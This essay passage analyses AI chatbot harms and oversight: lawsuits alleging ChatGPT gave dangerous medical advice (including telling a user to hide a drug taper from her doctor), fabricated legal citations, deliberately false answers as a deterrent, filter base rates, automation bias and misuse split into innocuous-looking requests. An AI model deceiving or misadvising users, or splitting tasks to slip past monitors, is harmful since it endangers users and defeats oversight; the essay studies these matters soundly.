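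As he recovered, the man explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). He could find advice only on cutting out sodium, so he decided to experiment with cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He had noticed acne, tiredness, poor sleep and unsteadiness, which the doctors later recognised as further signs of bromism. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

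The poisoning is well established, but ChatGPT's role in it is less certain. The doctors never saw the conversation. The man said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, though the report adds that this was "likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* later stated that the chatbot suggested the swap to the man, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

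If the doctors' guess is right, the man may have received a correct answer about chemistry and treated it as advice about food. That answer would have passed a test of accuracy. A pharmacist would probably have asked what the substance was for, which could have prevented the injury.

### Deaths and injuries in court

Three lawsuits against OpenAI make more direct claims. One concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy and died in February 2026. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and a test after her death found her medication level far below the laboratory's stated range. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to taper off the drug in about 25 days, because she thought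 it was affecting her speech and she had job interviews coming up. They also allege that ChatGPT advised her not to tell her doctor.

No court has decided whether the plan contributed to her death. Wan was already in danger, since she had begun having seizures almost daily around 2021 despite taking medication. The drug's label warns against stopping suddenly and calls for a gradual reduction over at least two weeks, so a 25-day schedule could have looked careful to someone who checked only its pace. If the allegations are true, the greater danger was that she was giving up a drug she needed without her doctor's knowledge.

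*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an earlier exchange reported by the New York Times. Wan asked whether she could cut her antidepressant pills without telling the doctor. ChatGPT said she could, describing this as a common method of "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly permit. Several medical professionals told the newspaper they had never heard the term. Wan had no easy way to know that, because it sounds like a medical textbook term. OpenAI said she had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

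Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax, a prescription sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. Their lawsuit attributes his death to the combination of those drugs with alcohol, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). Nelson knew he was taking a risk and wanted accurate information so that he could use the drugs safely. He had used ChatGPT for years. According to the complaint, as reported in Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026), he once told his mother that ChatGPT "had to be right" because it had access to everything on the internet.

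Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, survived a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, in July 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed by his lawyers, alleges that ChatGPT had advised him to stay in a recliner and avoid moving much. It says his doctors thought immobility had probably caused the clots. Hours before the emergency, he asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it allegedly told him this was very likely "not something dangerous".

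The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT gave fewer reminders to see a doctor as the conversations got longer. In October 2024 it had included one in an answer about numbness in the man's thigh. If that is right, single-question tests would overstate how often regular users get such reminders. OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

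We can't tell from these cases how often such injuries happen, because lawyers choose which messages to quote, and people who got to hospital in time because of a chatbot's advice have no reason to sue. But rare harms add up over many attempts for honest users as well as attackers, and there are far more honest users. If people ask 100 million health questions and one in a million leads to a serious injury, 100 people are seriously injured.

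### Whether errors protect anyone

Errors by the models of mid-2025 did hold novices back in the laboratory. But errors are a poor safeguard, because developers are trying to remove them, and should, since honest users need accurate answers. Rodriguez and colleagues have already found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that spoiled the novices' plans. Other safeguards have to replace these errors as models improve.

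Mistakes can also endanger the attacker. Someone who follows bad advice about a hazardous material may injure themselves, waste supplies that were hard to get, or end up in a hospital where the staff ask questions. Some attacks will end this way before they harm anyone else. But the danger deters only people who know about it, and a fluent answer gives little warning of it. A failed attempt can also hurt other people, such as the neighbours in a block of flats.

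### Deliberately wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues suggest using errors deliberately. They argue that a refusal is easy to recognise, so a determined person looks for another way to get the information. A plausible but wrong answer could make that person more confident while leading them to a dead end. Scale Labs, which helped run the study, also says in its summary that such answers to high-risk questions may deter people more effectively than refusals.

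This might work because a deliberately wrong answer is a persistent error. In the calculations, one such error in a ten-step plan reduces the chance of success to zero for as long as the person trusts the answer. Participants with models in the study were also easy to mislead, in that they were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure of an answer.

However, about 83% of the participants with models in the same study tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. An attacker who consults several models would be misled only if all of them gave compatible wrong answers, and nobody can make an open-weight model already in circulation do so. Zhang and colleagues report the advantage of deliberately wrong answers over refusals as an observation, but no group in their experiment received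 such answers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The harm to honest users depends on how well a provider can tell them from attackers. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are malicious, and a filter catches 90 of them but also flags one in a thousand of the honest ones. It would flag about 1,000 honest requests, or 11 for every malicious one it catches. If the model refuses flagged requests, those 1,000 people are annoyed and look elsewhere. If it gives wrong answers instead, they receive false information on a dangerous subject and have no reason to look elsewhere. Refusals are safe for honest users because anyone can recognise them, although this also makes them weak against attackers.

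The people such a filter flags by mistake would often be those who most need the truth, such as a laboratory worker asking how to deal with a spill, a doctor treating a poisoning or a researcher working on a vaccine. Anthropic's biology filter has already blocked work with plausible medical purposes. If the model had answered with convincing falsehoods instead of blocking the work, the scientists might have built months of research on them, and other laboratories might have relied on the results.

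A provider that deliberately gave false answers would also have to choose ones that are safe to follow. An answer that ruins an attacker's experiment might cause a fire in someone else's, and the provider would be responsible for having deliberately written it. The provider couldn't keep the practice secret for long, because experts would notice the wrong answers. After that, honest users would have reason to doubt every answer on a sensitive subject, including the correct ones. A nurse who asked how to treat an overdose and got the right answer might delay treatment to check it elsewhere.

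## Why people cannot check every output when volume is high

Because filters make mistakes, companies that run chatbots have people review some of what the filters flag. But a popular chatbot handles so many messages, and so few of them are harmful, that even a very accurate filter flags more harmless messages than people can read. Reviewers also overlook some of the harmful ones. Outside these companies, judges, editors and software developers have to check generated text they did not ask for.

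### The number of messages

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, about 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still gives this as OpenAI's latest official figure, although weekly users grew from about 700 million in July 2025 to more than a billion in August 2026. If messages grew at the same rate, people would now be sending about 3.6 billion a day. The true number may be higher, because people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*.

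If reading a message takes two minutes, checking 2.5 billion of them a day would take more than 10 million people working eight-hour days. Providers therefore use software to select which messages people review.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a chatbot receives a billion messages a day and the base rate of harmful messages, meaning their share of all messages, is one in a million. That is 1,000 harmful messages a day. A filter that catches 95% of them flags 950 and misses 50. If it also wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless messages, it produces about a million false alarms a day, because almost all of the billion messages are harmless.

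Precision is the share of flagged items that truly are what the filter looks for. If b is the base rate, c the share of harmful messages caught and f the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged, then

precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

In this example, the precision is just under 0.1%, or about one harmful message in every 1,050 flags. At two minutes each, a day's flags take about 33,400 hours to review, a full day's work for about 4,200 people.

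The provider can add a second filter that examines only the messages the first one flagged. Suppose it flags 90% of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones. It would then flag 855 of the 950 harmful messages and about 10,000 of the million false alarms.

| | First filter only | Both filters in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 950 | 855 |
| Harmless messages flagged | About 1,000,000 | About 10,000 |
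| Precision | 0.09% | 8% |
| Reviewers needed | About 4,200 | 45 |
| Harmful messages missed | 50 | 145 |

The second filter makes human review feasible, but it nearly triples the number of harmful messages that nobody reviews. Even so, 92% of the messages reviewers read are still harmless.

The workload depends almost entirely on false alarms, so catching more harmful messages hardly changes it. If the first filter caught all 1,000 harmful messages, it would add only 50 flags to the existing million. For half of a single filter's flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in a million, a thousand times fewer than in the example.

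The one-in-a-million base rate is invented, and some kinds of misuse are much more common. If one message in 10,000 were harmful, the precision of the first filter alone would rise to almost 9%. But the provider would then need about 4,600 reviewers, because the filter would flag 95,000 real cases on top of the same million false alarms.

A provider can also let the filter block messages without any human review. This takes no reviewer time, but the first filter alone would refuse a million harmless requests a day. Wrongly closing an account or reporting someone to the police does far more damage than a mistaken refusal, so human review matters most before those steps. A provider that skips it there will punish innocent people, whereas a disinformation operator can often skip checking because a bad post does the operation little harm.

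### When both filters make the same mistakes

The figure of 45 reviewers is optimistic because it depends on the filters' errors being independent. If they were, the second filter would be no more likely to flag a harmless message that the first had wrongly flagged than any other harmless message. But both filters may flag a crime novelist's question about poison, especially if their developers trained them on similar examples.

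If the second filter wrongly passed on 20% of the first filter's false alarms instead of 1%, reviewers would get about 200,000 flags a day. Precision would fall below 0.5%, and the provider would need about 840 reviewers. A second filter that wrongly flags 1% of all harmless messages would flag 10 million of them. In the worst case, those would include all of the first filter's million false alarms, and the second filter would save no work. Developers therefore need to test a second filter on messages the first has already flagged to find out how much it will help.

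Shared errors have much less effect on the number of harmful messages missed. Suppose the second filter would miss 100 of the 1,000 harmful messages if it checked them all. Together, the two filters miss 100 if those include all 50 that the first filter misses, and 150 if there is no overlap. If their errors are independent, they miss 145, so shared errors would reduce the total.

If the provider instead flags every message that either filter catches, fewer harmful messages get through when the filters' errors are independent. Only five a day would get past both filters, compared with 50 if the second filter missed everything the first one missed. Flagging this way would also produce about 11 million false alarms a day, which would take about 46,000 people to review.

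### Why reviewers miss rare cases

At two minutes a message, a reviewer reads 240 messages a day. About 19 of them are harmful when both filters are used, whereas with only the first filter the reviewer would see a harmful message about once every four days. The calculation so far assumes the reviewer recognises every harmful message.

Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and become readier to answer "no". In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported the same pattern in experts. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that researchers had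 slipped into their ordinary workload, where cancer is rare, but 12% when half of the cases were cancers.

The usual remedy, having several people judge each item and following the majority, can lead to more missed items. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and normal ones, knowing in advance what proportion was cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority of seven randomly chosen judgements of each picture missed even more.

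The reason is arithmetic. If each person is right with probability p and they judge independently, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.8, the formula gives about 0.90, so the group does better than one person. If p is 0.489, as it was for the cancerous cells, the formula gives about 0.48, slightly worse than one person. Adding reviewers makes a group more accurate only if each of them is right more than half the time. In practice, their errors also coincide because they all see few real cases, so a majority vote helps less than the formula predicts even when p is higher.

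In the chatbot example, 8% of what reviewers see after the second filter is harmful, close to the 10% in this experiment. If the reviewers missed half of the 855 harmful messages, the system would catch about 420 of the original 1,000. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the students had little training and had to judge each picture by its appearance. A message that plainly asks for help with a bombing is easier to recognise than an abnormal cell. But an ambiguous message may be just as hard, and if the provider lets the filters block messages automatically, they will already have stopped many of the plain ones.

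Attention also declines over a shift. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. The 4,200 reviewers in the example would work eight hours without breaks, so a realistic staff would have to be larger.

### Automation bias

Reviewers usually see an item together with a machine's verdict on it. People tend to defer to a machine's output and overlook its errors, a tendency called automation bias that researchers first described in aviation.

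*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of how wrong suggestions affect doctors' accuracy. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

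The radiologists were therefore much worse at catching the machine's errors than at reading mammograms. The experiment probably overstates how often this happens in a clinic, because the researchers invented the AI product and made it wrong in almost a third of the later cases. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes similar findings in pathology and for chest X-rays, where clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

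Ordinary users check little of what chatbots tell them, and even professionals assigned to review a model's writing can miss most of its errors. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients in which the researchers had planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions.

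The two biases can conflict when people review a filter's flags. Automation bias would lead reviewers to trust a flag, while long experience of false alarms would lead them to dismiss it. When nearly every flag is false, dismissal seems more likely. When people review messages that a filter has cleared, or drafts that a model has written, both biases favour approval.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

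The calculation so far treats each message as harmful or harmless, but some misuse is visible only across a series of messages. Anthropic describes a buyer in Russia who used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for government and defence customers. The buyer claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The goods included German magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand solar wafers made for space, and oxygen systems for aircrews.

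Most of the tasks were ordinary office work. Claude looked up suppliers, drafted requests for quotes in three languages and prepared tender documents, some with about 40 items. Anthropic writes that this activity is particularly hard to spot because each request seems "individually mundane". A person reading one request for a quote would approve it, and so would a perfect filter that judged each message separately.

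The buyer also had Claude write a director briefings that openly described the work as a way around European trade controls. A filter might have caught the briefings, but only someone who had also seen them would recognize the requests for quotes as part of the scheme.

Weak evidence can become strong when it accumulates. Suppose one buyer in a million works for a forbidden weapons programme, and a buyer sends messages of a kind that such buyers send twice as often as honest buyers do. After one such message, the odds that this buyer works for the programme are only about two in a million. After 20, they are about even, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. In practice the odds would rise much more slowly, because an honest buyer of aircraft parts also sends many similar messages, so the messages aren't independent evidence.

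To review whole accounts, the provider has to keep conversations long enough to compare them, which reduces everyone's privacy, and a reviewer needs far more than two minutes to read weeks of work. One account also doesn't always show everything. In several weapons cases, Anthropic found work spread over many sessions, none of which revealed the full purpose. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that the people behind such activity may use different companies' models at different stages, so no single provider sees all of it.

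A single flag can still lead investigators to the rest of an operation. Anthropic's biology filter blocked a grant application for research on a mosquito-borne virus. The application presented the research as civilian, but the work was to take place at a military institute. That combination prompted an investigation, which uncovered a platform serving dozens of researchers. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

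Even a complete record may leave the user's intention unclear, which is one reason Anthropic wants to limit advanced biological help to users it has vetted. Vetting should work for established laboratories but would put independent researchers at a disadvantage.

### When a provider tells the police

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 shows that a flag and a human review don't always lead to the right decision. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account, and the company banned it in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that people had reviewed the account to decide whether to close it and whether to tell the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI then required before making a referral.

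According to a TechCrunch story reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026), OpenAI staff debated whether to contact Canadian police about the suspect's ChatGPT conversations, which described gun violence. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, says OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting. The company then discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

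The number of messages can't explain the decision, because the filter worked and people read the conversations. The reviewers had to predict whether someone who wrote about violence would commit it, and most people who write about violence never do. They saw this account among others that came to nothing, so the case was less obvious then than it looks in hindsight. Nobody knows whether a report eight months before the attack would have prevented it.

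The base-rate problem applies at this stage too. Suppose reviewers find 10,000 worrying accounts in a year, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, reviewers might report 100 accounts to the police, including those of three attackers. Reporting all 10,000 would include all ten attackers, but the police would have to investigate 9,990 people who were not going to attack anyone. The investigations might frighten or hurt some of those people, and others might stop discussing violent thoughts with anybody.

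OpenAI has since moved towards reporting more users. O'Leary wrote that the company had revised its criteria in the months before the letter, with advice from experts on mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the new criteria, OpenAI can report users even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and it would now report the account it banned in June 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) reported that the company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

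These are a company's own rules, which it can change again. The Canadian government threatened to regulate if OpenAI did not act. Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that the law should require companies to be more open about their decisions instead of making more reports to the police.

Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, is closer to Geist's position. As published by the Parliament of Canada, it would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to self-harm, and to direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. Such a false alarm does little damage, since a novelist who triggers it can ignore the referral.

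The online safety bill would not require companies to report dangerous users. They would have to publish a safety plan with their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police and the number of notifications they made. The published version could not include the circumstances of each notification. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

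On 19 October, while the bill was still before Parliament, the government tabled a statement about the bill's effects on constitutional rights, published as Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). By then British Columbia had sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. The province also accuses the company of not delivering the reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

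### Courts and invented citations

Some people who have to check AI output can't control how much of it they receive, and nothing screens it before it reaches them. Judges and opposing lawyers are the best-documented example. A lawyer who relies on a chatbot may cite court decisions that don't exist, and the judge and opposing lawyers then have to check those citations.

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers had used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline and cited at least six invented decisions. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the false citations.

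The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which mostly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out mere allegations. The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that reviewed the list that month. The list grew by about five cases a day, though some of the additions may be older decisions reported late.

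The count doesn't measure how common the problem is. It omits invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before the court ruled on them. It also depends on people sending in cases, so countries whose courts publish fewer decisions are probably underrepresented. It can't be converted into an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants now prepare with AI.

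A false citation is easier to check than a suspicious message, because a legal database will show whether the decision exists. But other people have to do the checking. If a chatbot produces ten citations in a few seconds and each takes five minutes to look up, the other side's lawyer spends almost an hour on them, and the judge's staff may have to repeat the search. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Judge Linda Kevins of New York warning that such mistakes waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party.

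Looking up a citation also catches only the simplest kind of error. A real decision may not support the lawyer's argument, and the lawyer has to read it to find out. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialised tools that search a legal database before answering were still wrong in 17% to 33% of cases. It also mentions new rules in one American state that require people who submit filings to verify that the authorities exist and are accurately cited, which leaves the checking to the person who chose to use the chatbot.

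### Editors and software maintainers

In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped accepting stories after receiving about 500 machine-written submissions that month, along with about 700 written by people. The editors could recognise most of the machine-written stories, but only after opening them. Closing submissions saved the editors time but also shut out honest writers.

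Volunteers who maintain free software have had the same trouble with reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports looked like AI-generated rubbish, and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a real vulnerability. The maintainers could not safely ignore a plausible report, because a real flaw could endanger many users. A fluent description of a flaw that doesn't exist can take an expert hours to disprove. In January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports, which removed one reason to submit guesses.

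Fines, verification rules and the end of rewards make careless submissions less attractive to the sender. They can reduce the number of submissions, though they don't help reviewers read faster. These measures work less well against someone who intends harm and expects to lose their account anyway.

### Laws that require human oversight

Many governments have responded to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to supervise them. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that people generally can't do what the policies expect, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often make its results worse when they override it. He argues that the policies then do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe and by letting agencies and vendors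 blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

Green proposes that an agency that wants to use an algorithm should first have to show that it suits the decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency could go ahead. Under this rule, an agency could not rely on a reviewer's signature unless it had tested how many errors its reviewers catch.

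Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

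The Act recognises the problem that Green describes, but awareness may not solve it. The clinicians who followed wrong advice about chest X-rays had been warned that the system was unreliable. Requiring two people to confirm a match should help more. If each person confirms 10% of false matches, two who judge independently would both confirm only 1%. The benefit shrinks if both have seen the same high confidence score from the system, and a second check doesn't find people the system failed to match.

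Article 14 also wouldn't apply to most of the billion messages in the example. An ordinary chatbot conversation isn't a high-risk use under the Act, and the article requires that people be able to oversee a system, not that they read every output. If a law did require them to read every output, it would take millions of reviewers to comply or, more likely, reviewers would approve outputs they had no time to consider.

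### Automated and sampled review

Since people can't read everything, machines have to do most of the checking. AI companies already work this way with their own AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software. Less than 0.01% of the agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). In the chatbot example, two filters send people about 0.001% of messages, so a low percentage alone doesn't show that a company is careless. To judge that, we need to know how much the machines miss.

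An automated reviewer can examine every output without tiring, but it can miss most of the problems that people catch. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on the instruction files that tell AI agents how to work on a software project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns about these files. The AI reviewers found only 5% to 7% of the concerns that they could check against facts, such as outdated information. The best of them found 2.2% of the concerns about whether an instruction should exist at all.

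Where the outcome was on record, the files' authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed, compared with 55% of those the AI caught, so the missed concerns were not trivial. But the test measured agreement with human reviewers, who may have overlooked problems that the AI noticed. It also used an unusual kind of document, so the percentages don't apply to filters for dangerous requests.

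Automated checkers are also weak at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that models checking AI-written medical notes were much worse at noticing missing information than incorrect information. Five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and letting the models vote, did not make them good enough to use on individual notes. The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues also missed most omissions, but no more often than they missed other errors. Human reviewers may therefore add the most to automated checking when they look for omissions.

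It can help to have people check some of the items that a machine has cleared. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for an American programme that helps people buy food. It compared reviewing only the payments that an AI flagged with adding ordinary review, which also finds errors in unflagged cases. When the AI detected 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged payments brought 17 jurisdictions down to the target error rate, and adding ordinary review raised that number to 25. When the AI detected all of those errors, the figures were 21 and 27.

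The combination did better with a weak AI than flags alone did with a perfect AI. But payment errors are common, and the simulation assumed that 80% of the AI's flags were right, compared with 8% in the chatbot example. Sampling is much less useful for finding very rare cases. If 42 people reviewed 10,000 random chatbot messages a day, they would find a harmful one about once every 100 days, even if they never missed any.

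A provider can improve on this by sampling where harmful messages are more likely to be. In the example, the second filter clears about 990,000 messages a day that the first had flagged, and 95 of them are harmful. A random 10,000 of these would contain about one harmful message a day. Reviewing that sample would miss the other 94, but over a few months the provider would learn what kinds of harmful message the second filter wrongly clears.

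Checking a random sample of outputs is a good way to find common faults. If 5% of a chatbot's answers about medicines are wrong, experts who check 1,000 randomly chosen answers will find about 50 errors and can estimate the true rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The estimate would be just as precise if the chatbot had given a billion such answers. Sampling doesn't protect the people who already received wrong answers, but the developer learns what to correct for later users.

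*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes testing the whole system by planting known flaws and counting how many get past both the machines and the people. If two filters catch 95% and 90% of harmful messages and reviewers recognise 70% of what reaches them, the whole system catches about 60% (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7). Publishing only the 95% figure would be very misleading. By planting 200 messages, a provider could measure the overall rate to within about 7 percentage points, but only for the kinds of harm its testers thought to plant.

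Planted cases can also keep reviewers alert. Epping and colleagues ran a second experiment on a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on some of them. In every group, 20% of the images without feedback showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these cancerous images when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when only 20% were. In the chatbot example, adding 1,000 known harmful messages to the daily queue would double the share of harmful messages from 8% to 16% and require about four more reviewers. It would probably also cause more false alarms, since people who expect to find something find it more often.

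The proposal's other measure is how long it takes for a monitor to flag an action, a person to review the flag and somebody to fix the problem. A chatbot's answer reaches the user within seconds unless a filter holds it back. A reviewer who reads a delivered answer the next day can close the account or warn somebody, but the user already has the answer.
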